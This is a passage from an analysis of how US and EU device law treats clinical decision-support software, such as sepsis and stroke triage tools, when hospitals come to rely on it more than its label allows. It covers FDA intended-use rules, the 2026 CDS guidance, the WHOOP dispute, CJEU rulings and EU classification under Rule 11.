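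*Four Ways FDA's New Intended Use Regulations* (2021), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, criticizes the rule for turning a test based on claims into an open-ended one of relevance. The FDA replies that the test was never limited to claims, and that companies have had little difficulty with it in nearly seventy years. The cases the agency cites make its historical argument the stronger one. But a maker of hospital software still can't predict how much help it can give a hospital before that help, combined with what the maker knows, becomes evidence of a new use.

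The proviso protects only devices that the FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorized, or that are exempt from premarket notification. A company that sells software without review, on the ground that it is not a device, therefore gets no protection if hospitals use it as one. Some decision support is exempt under separate criteria. The proviso also does not cover use by patients at home, because it refers only to health care providers. The FDA's definition of that term includes registered nurses, so the proviso covers use by a nurse who follows a sepsis protocol.

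### When the FDA can see misuse coming

Many devices reach the US market through a premarket notification (510(k)). The maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which includes having the same intended use. At this stage, intended use depends much more on the maker's words than it does under 21 CFR 801.4. Under section 513(i)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA's determination of intended use "shall be based upon the proposed labeling".

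Even if a reviewer suspects that hospitals will treat patients based on a flag alone, the reviewer can't evaluate the software as though the maker had proposed that use. But the FDA can require a statement about that use in the labeling if there is a "reasonable likelihood" that people will use the device that way and doing so could cause harm. The head of the FDA unit that regulates devices must make this finding personally and in writing, after giving the maker a chance to consult. If the labeling then includes the statement and the device meets the other requirements for equivalence, the FDA must clear it.

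Congress thus let the FDA respond to predictable misuse, but only by requiring a warning. The maker doesn't have to test how the device performs in the likely use, and nobody has to check whether clinicians heed the warning. For sepsis software, the provision would add little, because every label must already carry such a warning.

The provision could become more useful once hospitals have used a product. If the maker later submits a new version for clearance, records of hospitals treating patients based on the flag alone would be good evidence that others are likely to do the same. The FDA could then require a more specific warning than it could have justified the first time.

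A doctor may use a cleared device off-label without the FDA's permission. Section 1006, set out in the United States Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024), bars any reading of the Act that would interfere with a practitioner's authority "to prescribe or administer any legally marketed device" to a patient for any condition, as long as the practitioner is acting within a legitimate relationship with the patient.

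Under section 1006, the FDA can still enforce restrictions on a device's sale, distribution or labeling, and companies still may not promote unapproved uses. Since December 2022, the FDA has also been able to ban a device for particular intended uses while leaving it on the market for others. According to the amendment notes in the United States Code's *Title 21*, a device banned for a use is not "legally marketed" for that use, so section 1006 no longer protects it. A ban is a drastic remedy, and the FDA would be unlikely to impose one because a hospital gives a sepsis flag too much weight.

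Section 1006 fits a doctor who chooses a device for a patient better than it fits a hospital protocol. When nurses must start fluids for every flagged patient, no practitioner has yet decided that a particular patient needs them, so the section arguably doesn't protect the protocol. But the FDA would still need to identify a rule the hospital had broken, and the intended-use regulation addresses the people responsible for a product's labeling and those who distribute or sell it.

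### Stroke software and the 2022 letter

The FDA faced a similar gap between label and practice with software that looks for large vessel occlusion, a blockage in a main brain artery that often causes stroke. Doctors can often remove the clot, but brain tissue dies during any delay. The software analyzes a scan and alerts the stroke team if it suspects a blockage, so a specialist can read the scan sooner. The FDA cleared it for triage and notification. An imaging physician is supposed to read every scan, flagged or not.

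N12 places triage at the "drive" level, so this software's labeled role is already substantial. If a stroke team uses the alert as the diagnosis, or treats the absence of an alert as ruling out a blockage, the software moves up to the "diagnose" level.

On April 11, 2022, the FDA warned health care providers in a letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, that using this software beyond its intended purpose could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death. The agency reported that information from real-world use suggested that providers "may not be aware of the intended use of these devices". It did not describe any injuries or estimate how many hospitals were involved.

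The FDA recommended that providers never use the flag in place of an imaging physician's reading, remember that an unflagged scan may still show a blockage, and check which arteries their product covers, since some products do not cover all of them. The agency said it was working with manufacturers to make sure providers understood the software's purpose and design, but it did not accuse the manufacturers of intending a diagnostic use.

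That approach is consistent with the law. The FDA's information was about hospitals, and under the 2021 amendment, a maker's knowledge of the same facts would not be enough to establish a new intended use. Section 1006 also gives the agency little room to order doctors to stop. But the letter treats the problem largely as a lack of awareness. Time pressure may also contribute, and reminding teams what the label says would not give them more time. In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the physician Vivek Bansal suggests that any overreliance may come from teams trying to do the right thing for patients under tight time constraints.

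The way the alerts arrive may add to the temptation. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* describes a trial in which hospitals automatically sent scans to Viz.AI's software. Transmission and analysis took less than five minutes on average, and the result appeared as an alert on the care team's phones. Team members could view the images and message each other in the same app, so they could check the finding themselves, but they could also start discussing treatment before they had a radiologist's report.

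In July 2023, the FDA added a study to its letter without changing its recommendations. The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2023) describes it as an FDA-funded study of two widely used products, carried out with FDA researchers and two medical institutions. Kunst and colleagues (2023) found that the software's performance depended greatly on which arteries they counted. The table shows the share of real blockages the software detected in the 642 cases they examined at one hospital.

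| Arteries included | Blockages detected |
|---|---|
| Internal carotid and first segment of the middle cerebral artery | 90.7% |
| Also the second segment of the middle cerebral artery | 76.4% |
| All proximal vessels (those nearest the start of the brain's arterial network) | 59.4% |

The maker had reported a figure of 87.8 percent without specifying the arteries. At the other hospital, the other product detected 59.9 percent of blockages across all proximal vessels. If a radiologist promptly reads every scan, a missed blockage means only that the scan isn't moved to the front of the queue, but if the team takes the lack of an alert to mean there is no blockage, the patient may lose the chance of treatment. The study measured the software's accuracy, so it shows how dangerous that habit would be but not how common it is.

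*CATalyze-AI*, published in 2026, gives some indirect evidence about practice. It followed the introduction of triage software in a network where smaller hospitals transfer stroke patients to a larger center. Among patients whose plain CT scan the software rated as likely to show a blockage, 66 percent had a procedure to remove a clot, compared with 29 percent of those whose scan it rated as unlikely to show one. For CT scans that show the blood vessels, the figures were 67 and 26 percent.

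Doctors in this network treated more than a quarter of the patients who received a low rating, so they evidently did not take the rating as conclusive. Patients with a real blockage would tend to get both a high rating and the procedure, so the higher treatment rate after a high rating doesn't show that the software drove the decision. Transfer decisions were also no faster after the network began using the software. These results are reassuring, but they come from one network, and hospitals with fewer specialists may behave differently.

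Those hospitals most need the help. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Decision Support for Emergency Triage of Large Vessel Occlusion*, note that a blockage is hard to recognize on a plain CT scan outside specialist settings. They advise against using the software to rule out a blockage or to make transfer decisions by itself, and they warn of automation bias among non-experts. A doctor who can't see the blockage on the scan would also have trouble noticing that the software has missed it.

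### WHOOP and the limits of a disclaimer

The FDA was much stricter with WHOOP, which makes a screenless fitness band. Its Blood Pressure Insights feature estimated users' blood pressure daily from overnight sensor data, calibrated with an ordinary cuff reading. According to The FDA Group's *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown*, WHOOP stated in bold in a blog post that the feature "is not a medical device and cannot diagnose or manage medical conditions". WHOOP argued that the feature was wellness software, which the Act excludes from the definition of a device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease.

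The FDA rejected that argument in its *Warning Letter* (2025), dated July 14. It reasoned that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated with the diagnosis of hypo- and hypertension", whatever WHOOP calls it. The feature displayed readings on a gauge with green, yellow and orange zones to indicate a target range. The FDA had also cleared other blood pressure monitors whose labels did not mention diagnosing either condition. It concluded that the company's disclaimers could not outweigh what the product did by design.

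The FDA then wrote that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension, and that this demonstrated the "inefficacy of such disclaimers". This part of the letter is the most relevant to role drift because the agency used customers' behavior to show that a written limit was not working. But it cited that behavior to support a conclusion it had already drawn from the design and the company's statements. Mintz's *FDA Warning Letter Reminds Industry that Wellness Claims Only Go So Far* (2025) likewise describes the letter as a reminder that a product's features can establish its intended use.

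Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* reported in August 2025 that WHOOP would not disable its blood pressure feature. On January 6, 2026, the FDA updated its guidance on low-risk wellness products. SGB Online's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* describes the update as a change of position, under which blood pressure measurements used solely for wellness need not be regulated as medical devices.

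The dispute ended on June 17, 2026, when the FDA wrote in its *Closeout Letter* (2026) that it did not intend to enforce the device requirements for the feature "as modified". The agency cited WHOOP's changes to the product and its labeling, as well as the updated guidance. The letter does not describe the changes, so it is hard to tell whether they or the guidance mattered more. It also covers only the modified feature, and under the guidance the FDA does not examine whether such a product is legally a device. In effect, the FDA allowed WHOOP to continue without ruling that its original argument was right.

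A maker of cleared hospital software would start from a stronger position than WHOOP did. The FDA had not authorized WHOOP's blood pressure feature for any use, and the people using it to monitor hypertension were customers, not clinicians, so the 2021 proviso did not apply. The agency could also point to a mismatch between the disclaimer and the design on the day the product went on sale, whereas role drift happens later and may occur without the company changing anything.

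### When role drift could become a new intended use

The FDA would first have to show that the drift amounts to a different use. The agency defines an unapproved use of a cleared device as one outside the device's indications for use, and a clinician can give an output more weight while staying within them. If nurses order blood tests whenever the Bayesian Health flag appears, the flag drives care under N12, but the nurses are arguably following its US label, under which clinicians are supposed to consider laboratory data alongside the flag. Giving antibiotics on the flag alone would be a clearer departure, because the label includes a warning against relying on the flag alone.

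The FDA would then have to connect the new use to the maker. The table shows how the agency's stated principles apply to the sepsis flag, assuming hospitals have begun to treat patients based on the flag alone. A court might weigh the facts of a real case differently.

| What the maker does | Likely effect on intended use |
|---|---|
| Sees the practice in its usage data | Not enough without other evidence |
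| Warns hospitals about the danger | Would not ordinarily count as evidence of a new use |
| Teaches new customers to follow the same practice | Strong evidence, since its representatives are recommending the use |
| Adds a function that orders antibiotics when the flag appears | Strong evidence from the design, and the function may need its own clearance |

Many real cases would fall between these. A company might help a hospital write its sepsis protocol, at the hospital's request, and the protocol might then go further than the label. In a 1984 case the FDA cites, about a device called the Toftness Radiation Detector, the court inferred the intended use partly from testimony that people had treated patients with it. The court also considered the defendant's training program and financial arrangements. By analogy, a software company would be at greater legal risk if it trained the nurses,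 or if its fee depended on how many flagged patients they treated.

It also matters who changes the design. If hospital staff link the flag to an automatic order for antibiotics, the maker's product keeps the same design, and the maker's intention may not have changed. If a records company resells the flag with the automatic order built in, that company has its own intention. Under 21 CFR 801.4, a seller who intends a different use from the original maker's must provide adequate labeling for that use. The regulation mentions packers, distributors and sellers, so a hospital that changes the software only for its own patients does not clearly fall within it.

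There is a good case for not treating a company's knowledge of an off-label use as intent. If a company became responsible for every off-label use it discovered, it would have a reason not to study how hospitals use its product. The 2021 proviso removes much of that disincentive, but it also lets a company watch its software's role grow, in detail and in real time, without having to seek authorization for the larger role.

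The company still has safety duties. The FDA noted in its 2020 proposal that the amendment would not affect makers' obligations to report serious adverse events, correct misleading labeling or carry out recalls. The agency could learn of drift through these duties if someone connects an injury to the software, but that connection is easy to miss. When a patient gets fluids she should not have had, the hospital may record a nurse's or doctor's mistake, and the flag that prompted it may never appear in a report.

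## When does advisory software fall outside US device review altogether?

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support (CDS) software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA doesn't review this software, known as non-device CDS, before it goes on sale. Unlike device makers, its makers don't have to report serious injuries or other adverse events to the FDA. Whether a product qualifies depends partly on what its maker intends clinicians to do with the advice.

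### The four criteria

The exclusion is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the U.S. Code lists as 21 U.S.C. 360j(o). The FDA divides it into four criteria, and software must meet all of them. The maker must intend the software to:

1. work without acquiring, processing or analyzing a medical image, a signal from a device that tests samples such as blood, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements, such as a heart monitor;
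2. display, analyze or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines;
3. support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition;
4. enable that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on any of them in diagnosing or treating an individual patient.

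The first two criteria mostly concern the software's inputs, so careful wording does little to help a maker meet them. The stroke software in the FDA's 2022 letter is a device because it analyzes scans, however modestly its maker describes its role. A single laboratory blood glucose result counts as medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern. The third criterion limits the exclusion to advice for professionals, so software that gives patients the same advice remains a device.

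### Intent and the opportunity to review

The fourth criterion comes closest to the distinction between informing and driving. The software must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation "so that it is not the intent" that the professional "rely primarily" on it.

Both parts of the criterion concern the maker's intent. The maker must design the software so that a clinician can check its advice, and must not intend the clinician to rely mainly on that advice. Neither part requires anyone to do the checking. Even if every doctor at a hospital accepts every recommendation without reviewing its basis, the software can still meet the criterion, as long as the maker gave them a real opportunity to do that review and didn't intend them to skip it.

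The statute is stricter in one respect, because it refers to "any" of the recommendations. Software doesn't qualify for the exclusion if its maker intends clinicians to review the difficult cases but rely primarily on the software for the routine ones.

The FDA's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the criteria. In its simplified summary of the fourth criterion, the agency writes that the software provides enough information that the user "does not rely primarily" on a recommendation. The FDA sets no limit on how often clinicians may accept advice without reviewing it, and doesn't ask makers to find out how often they do, even though the phrase sounds like a claim about clinicians' behavior.

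FDA Law Blog's *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation* (2017) raised a related problem soon after Congress passed the law. Decision support can give ordinary doctors access to the expertise of the best ones, but ordinary doctors are likely to rely on it more heavily. The wording of the statute suggests that this reliance would not make the software a device unless the maker intended doctors to rely on it that way. The FDA's main response is to recommend that makers name the intended professional user and explain the software in terms that user can understand. The agency's definition of a health care professional ranges from physicians to licensed practical nurses and technologists, so the basis for a recommendation may mean little to some permitted users even if a cardiologist could review it in a minute.

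### What makers should disclose

The current guidance is dated January 29, 2026. It replaced a version from January 6, which had replaced one from 2022. The guidance is not binding, and a maker may meet the fourth criterion in another way.

The FDA recommends that the software or its labeling state the intended use, users and patients. It should also identify the information the software needs and explain in plain language how the maker developed and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies. The output should alert the clinician to relevant facts about the patient, such as missing or unexpected values. The FDA also wants makers to put the information that matters most to the decision first, to avoid overloading clinicians.

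Two of the agency's examples show that disclosure can determine whether software is a device. One program lists treatment options for patients with kidney failure. It meets the fourth criterion because its maker identifies the inputs, the practice guidelines and how the patient's details match those guidelines. Another program has a similarly modest role, listing follow-up options after a mammogram, and is not for urgent use. It is a device because its maker doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, details of the training and validation data, or the variables that most influenced the recommendation.

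Makers can therefore choose whether their software counts as a device. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026), some companies show clinicians the data, sources and logic behind a recommendation and treat their software as non-device CDS. Others with similar software keep that information proprietary, which makes their product a device. Disclosure can take a product out of FDA review even if no one reads it.

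Research on reliance gives little reason to think disclosure is enough. In the experiment discussed earlier, explanations did not help participants override wrong advice, and the software's displayed confidence made little difference to the Swedish ambulance dispatchers.

The FDA comes closest to asking for evidence about users when it says that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases to evaluate whether their software meets the fourth criterion. Such testing could show that clinicians can't find or don't understand the basis for a recommendation. But the agency doesn't specify which cases need testing or what result would be good enough. Testing before launch also can't show whether clinicians still look at the basis after a year of mostly good advice.

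### Automation bias and urgent decisions

The FDA's guidance defines automation bias as over-reliance on automated suggestions. The agency reasons that this bias increases in urgent situations because the user has too little time to consider other information. It therefore considers software intended for a critical, time-sensitive task to fail the fourth criterion.

One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that analyzes a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and alerts a professional. This software wouldn't qualify for the exclusion even if its maker added a full explanation to every alert. Here the FDA predicts how clinicians will behave based on the kind of decision they face, rather than relying only on the maker's stated hopes.

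Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA supports its concern with only a 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute. The citation is thin, but newer experiments with physicians and radiologists leave little doubt that clinicians sometimes follow wrong advice. The evidence that time pressure makes this worse is more mixed, as the pathology study showed. The FDA's conclusion doesn't depend on that evidence, because clinicians without enough time can't review the basis for a recommendation, whatever their biases.

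The FDA's 2022 guidance discussed automation and time pressure under the third criterion, and its 2026 guidance moved them to the fourth. Software must meet all four criteria to fall outside device review, so Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) is wrong to treat the move as a removal that lets more software escape regulation. Another law firm's article, Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026), describes time pressure as a factor under the fourth criterion. The FDA does say it "considers" time pressure, but it also states flatly that software for critical, time-sensitive tasks does not qualify.

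The FDA made a smaller change on January 29, deleting a reference to time-critical decisions and calling this a minor correction. *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), written by Polsinelli lawyers in the National Law Review, had already noted that the January 6 version still mentioned such decisions under the third criterion and suggested this might be an oversight.

### One recommendation instead of a list

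Under the 2022 guidance, software was a device if it gave a clinician a single, specific answer instead of a list of options, or if it produced a risk score for a specific disease. The FDA still holds that a "specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive" fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate, and the software otherwise meets all the criteria, the agency now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, which means the software is still legally a device but the FDA does not plan to enforce the device requirements against it.

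For example, a program may recommend a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. If it also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the policy no longer covers it.

Under this new policy, moving time pressure to the fourth criterion has a practical effect. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) write in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the move "doesn't change anything", because urgent software already failed the third criterion. But the policy excuses some failures of the third criterion, so if time pressure had stayed there alone, the maker of an urgent program with a single output could have argued that the policy covered it. The maker can't make that argument when the program fails the fourth criterion.

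The law firm Covington points out that the old rule seemed to require a list of options even when only one was appropriate. Adding inferior options would not help clinicians or patients.

In the new rule, the FDA does not explain how to establish that only one option is appropriate. In one of its examples, diagnostic software may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but the software itself has to determine this for each patient. If it is wrong, the clinician sees one mistaken diagnosis and no alternatives that might raise doubt. The clinician can still review the basis for the recommendation but has less reason to do so.

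### The same score over two periods

Several of the FDA's examples pair software it would not oversee with similar software it would. In three of them, a difference in urgency separates the two.

| Enforcement discretion | Continued FDA oversight |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
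| Estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

The cardiovascular score uses the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and the result of a blood test for BNP. These are separate pieces of medical information rather than images or continuous signals, so both versions meet the first two criteria. Both fail the third because they give a specific output about a disease. The long-term version can still meet the fourth, because a clinician has time to check the inputs and the reasoning, and enforcement discretion then covers its failure of the third. The FDA does not spell out why the 24-hour version is different, but the reason follows from its view of urgent tasks. A warning about the next 24 hours calls for action the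 same day, so the software also fails the fourth criterion and enforcement discretion is not available.

The line resembles N12's distinction between "inform" and "drive". According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a more recent FDA paper draws a similar contrast between a score for a future cardiovascular event and an instruction to seek emergency care.

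Gonzalez and Newberger observe that the FDA doesn't say how long the prediction period in its example must be. The agency refers only to "future" events, so a score for the next ten years presumably qualifies, but a score for the next month might not. The example also illustrates a policy on single options poorly, because a risk score is not an option. It makes more sense read as a decision that simple risk scores need less oversight when nobody has to act on them quickly. The same score would still lose enforcement discretion if it also used genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation.

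### When a hospital attaches an immediate action

Suppose a hospital buys the long-term score and orders its nurses to send every patient with a risk above 20 percent to the emergency department the same day. The maker didn't suggest this and doesn't know about it. The output now triggers immediate action, so it has at least reached the "drive" level. But the maker still intends clinicians to take their time considering the score, and the software shows them the basis for it. The software's legal position has probably not changed under the FDA's reading of the criteria.

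The hospital's rule does not make the product a good 24-hour score. If a patient has a 20 percent risk over ten years, spread evenly, the chance of an event on any given day is about 1 in 16,000. The hospital would send many people to the emergency department unnecessarily, and studies that validated the score over ten years would not show how well it predicts events within 24 hours.

More plausibly, the hospital might have nurses start a cholesterol-lowering drug under a standing order for everyone above the threshold. This rule would be harder to criticize and could be good medicine, because the drug treats a long-term risk. But no one would review the basis of the score for the individual patient, even though there would be time to. The FDA infers from the slow pace of a decision that a clinician will have a chance to review the advice, but a hospital can remove that chance even when the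 disease is not urgent.

If the FDA learned of such a rule and considered it dangerous, its options would depend on why the software had not been reviewed. The long-term score is legally a device, but the FDA has used its enforcement discretion not to apply device requirements to it. The agency could withdraw that discretion without showing that the maker's intentions had changed, and the 2021 proviso on off-label use would not protect the maker.

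Software that meets all four criteria is harder for the FDA to regulate. Unless the maker's intent has changed, the agency would need to use a separate power in section 520(o)(3). It would have to find that use of the software is "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences", publish a proposed order with its evidence, allow at least 30 days for comment and then issue a final order. The law lists matters the agency must consider, including the harm if the software fails to perform as intended and whether professionals have a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis for its output. The list doesn't include how often professionals carry out that review, but evidence that they don't could help show that harm is likely. Even a final order would cover only the software function, not the hospital's rule.

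The FDA may also never hear about the problem. The Cures Act requires a report every two years on the benefits and risks of non-device software. In its *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024), the FDA found more benefits than risks. But Hall Render's *FDA Requests Input on Non-Device Software Functions and Patient Safety* (2026) notes the agency's warning that harm may be underrepresented because nobody has to report it. In July 2026, the FDA asked hospitals, makers and others for evidence for the next report, including on how they monitor overreliance, but hospitals that don't monitor it will have little evidence to send.

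### How much did the 2026 guidance loosen?

Law firms disagree about how much the revision changed. Sheppard Mullin calls the FDA's January changes a significant shift, Cooley calls the changes to this guidance incremental, and Covington sees no fundamental move toward deregulation. Part of the disagreement comes from treating enforcement discretion as the statutory exclusion. Cooley writes that software with a single recommendation can count as non-device CDS. Mondaq's *FDA Loosens The Reins* describes such software as both outside the device definition and subject to enforcement discretion. The guidance supports neither reading, because software that is not a device would not need enforcement discretion. As Covington observes, the FDA kept its interpretation of the statute and changed what it intends to enforce.

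This difference hardly matters to a maker that wants to sell a product next month. In practice, the FDA has loosened its policy considerably for software that gives one answer about a non-urgent decision, including some risk scores that the 2022 guidance treated as devices. It also asks for less technical detail and accepts a summary of the general approach at a level that suits the user. Almost nothing has changed for software used in urgent decisions. The cases in between remain uncertain because the FDA defines neither "time-critical" nor "clinically appropriate".

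### Innovation and unseen risk

FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The revision also addresses a long-standing complaint that the 2022 guidance covered too much software. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022) reported that the guidance disqualified several types of software that an earlier draft would have exempted. According to RAPS's *Senate HELP proposes reforms*, a Senate committee report contrasted this broad approach with Congress's decision to exclude many such tools.

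Overly strict rules can also make software worse. The Polsinelli lawyers report that former FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb was among those who feared that, to avoid device regulation, developers would limit what their products can do. Doctors would then get less useful tools, with no clear gain in safety. Full device review seems especially hard to justify for a long-term risk score that uses a few familiar measurements and that a clinician can check against published guidelines.

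The American Hospital Association's *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (2026) asks the FDA to make the single-recommendation policy permanent, arguing that recommendations are only one of many inputs to a clinician's decision. The software is supposed to work that way, but the nurses in Nevada and California described sepsis protocols in which an alert came with instructions. Hospitals write those protocols, so their association's argument would be more convincing with data on how often clinicians depart from the advice.

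Gonzalez and Newberger accept that the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software. But they warn that software that gives risk scores or likely diagnoses may endanger patients if its makers haven't validated it properly, and they ask whether the agency put innovation ahead of safety. The agency also made the changes without first seeking public comment. It recommends that makers describe their validation studies to clinicians, but for software outside review, it doesn't check those descriptions before sale. Clinicians can't easily check them either. The weaknesses of Epic's first sepsis model, for example, came to light only through an outside test.

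These objections are a reason to keep the policy as enforcement discretion, which the FDA can withdraw if evidence of harm appears. The hospital association also wants the FDA to develop standards for evaluating AI-enabled devices after hospitals start using them. If single-recommendation software permanently stopped counting as a device, those standards would presumably not apply to it.

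## Do European, British and Australian regulators go by claims or by use?

Regulators in all three places start from the maker's claims. In the European Union (EU), those claims largely determine whether software is a medical device and what its risk class is. Actual use matters later, because makers must plan for predictable misuse and look for it once their products are on sale. EU law can also place a maker's duties on a hospital that changes a product's purpose, but it is unclear whether writing a protocol counts as such a change.

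### Whose words define the purpose

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers products "intended by the manufacturer" for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment. Article 2(12) lists the sources for determining that intention: the manufacturer's label, instructions, promotional or sales materials and statements, and clinical evaluation, which is its assessment of the evidence that the device works safely. Annex VIII then bases the risk class on the intended purpose.

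The list is narrower than the evidence the FDA may consider, because it leaves out how customers behave and what the maker knows about it. If every hospital that bought a sepsis flag treated patients based on the flag alone, that practice would not be part of the intended purpose. But the list does include sales statements, so it would count if a company's representative told a hospital that the flag could replace a doctor's assessment. Article 7 also prohibits makers from suggesting uses beyond the purpose for which the device passed its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the legal requirements.

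The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on what EU law means, confirmed in *Brain Products* (C-219/11) that the maker's intention matters. The case concerned ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Doctors use such recordings to diagnose patients, but ActiveTwo's maker, the Dutch company BioSemi, sold it to researchers who study cognition. Covington's *CJEU clarifies medical device borderline* (2012) explains that a product can meet the rest of the definition of a medical device and still fall outside the device rules if its maker does not intend a medical purpose.

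In a non-binding opinion given before the Court ruled, the Advocate General proposed that a product should count as a device, whatever its maker calls it, if by its very nature it serves only medical purposes (William Fry, *Advocate General clarifies definition of medical devices*). ActiveTwo did not meet this test because it had a real use in research. Software that predicts sepsis in hospital patients would probably count as a device.

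In *Snitem* (C-329/16), an industry association and Philips challenged a French rule requiring software that helps doctors prescribe drugs to obtain a national certificate. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017) held that a software function is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The software qualified even though it did not act on the patient's body and the doctor could ignore its warnings. The EU has no equivalent of the US exclusion for decision support whose basis a clinician can review.

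### What the wristband case adds

On July 2, 2026, the Court ruled on a much simpler product, a blank hospital wristband. The maker, Zebra Technologies, had advertised that the wristbands help staff give the right drug to the right patient. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) reports that the Court set two conditions for a device. The maker's statements about use must indicate a medical purpose, and the product must be objectively capable of serving one. The wristbands met neither condition, because general claims about patient safety did not describe a medical use and a wristband identifies a patient no differently from a nameplate.

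The objective condition concerns what a product can do, not what people do with it. Nurses rely on wristbands during medical care, but the Court did not consider that sufficient. Sidley's *Is my product a medical device?* also points out that hospitals could later print patient information on the bands, but that this possibility did not change the bands' status when they were supplied.

In *Patient Wristbands as Medical Devices or Mere Identification Tools?* (2026), the law firm Heuking reads more into the ruling and says the objective condition also prevents makers from avoiding regulation by not mentioning a medical purpose. That is hard to reconcile with a test that has two necessary conditions, because a maker who states no medical purpose fails one of them. BioSemi stayed outside the rules in much the same way.

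A better safeguard is the Court's instruction, which Osborne Clarke also reports, to interpret the maker's statements as the recipient would. If a company advertised early detection of sepsis but added in small print that its product was not a medical device, any hospital reading the advertisement would still understand that the product was meant to detect sepsis.

### Why "inform" matters less under Rule 11

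Once software counts as a device, Rule 11 of Annex VIII usually determines its class. The classes run from I, the lowest risk, through IIa and IIb to III. The makers of most class I devices can declare for themselves that their product meets the requirements. For devices in class IIa and above, a notified body, which is an independent organization designated by an EU country, has to assess the product.

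Rule 11 puts software in class IIa if it provides information "used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes". The class rises to IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration. A separate part of the rule covers software that monitors processes such as breathing, and all other software is in class I.

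The rule covers outputs "used to take decisions", whether they inform those decisions or drive them, so a maker can't reach class I by describing its software's advice as a minor contribution. The higher classes depend on how much harm a decision could do, and the rule does not mention how much weight the clinician gives to the software. Read literally, it would put the sepsis flag in class III however small a role the maker claimed for it, because a wrong decision about sepsis can kill.

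The official guidance, from the Medical Device Coordination Group of EU country representatives, is less strict. *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), known as MDCG 2019-11, also states that this part of Rule 11 applies to medical device software in general. But it includes a table, described as illustrative, that matches the EU classes to N12's levels.

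| State of the condition | Output informs | Output drives | Output treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IIa | IIb | III |
| Serious | IIa | IIa | IIb |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The choice between "inform" and "drive" changes the class only for critical conditions, whereas in N12 it also changes the category for serious ones. Even for sepsis, choosing "inform" would only lower the class from IIb to IIa, and a notified body would still assess the product.

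Three of the group's examples involve critical conditions. Software that diagnoses acute stroke from images, so that doctors can decide on treatment, is in class III. An app that detects abnormal heartbeats to guide a physician's diagnosis is in class IIb. Software that ranks chemotherapy options for people with a BRCA gene mutation is in class IIa, because the group considers that it only informs.

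The chemotherapy example is the least convincing. A ranked list shows the oncologist which treatment the software ranks first, and a poor choice of chemotherapy can do irreversible harm, so the wording of Rule 11 would suggest class III. The guidance is not legally binding, so a court could prefer that reading.

The group has since revised its guidance, and the European Commission announced the revision on June 17, 2025 (*Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1*). Sobande found useful clarifications, including a scope that expressly covers AI, but no substantive changes (*European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, 2025).

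A May 2025 draft of the revision heavily emphasizes the maker's statement of purpose, which should describe every medical function and leave no ambiguity about use. The Medical Device Coordination Group also notes in the draft that the same device might belong in a different class if the "healthcare context/situation" in which people use it changes. The group thus acknowledges that a device's class can become wrong after it goes on sale. But the draft doesn't explain who should notice the change, or what a maker should do if a hospital caused it.

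### The proposal to change Rule 11

On December 16, 2025, the European Commission proposed a broad revision of the device rules (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). The proposal would amend Rule 11 and write "inform" and "drive" into the law. According to RAPS, a Commission official said the aim was to align software classes better with clinical risk and avoid classifying software too high.

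The amendment would lower the class of some software. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), the main benefit for makers is that devices moving to a low enough class would no longer need a notified body. Significantly more software could end up in class I, according to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices EU Commission proposes MDR and IVDR revision*.

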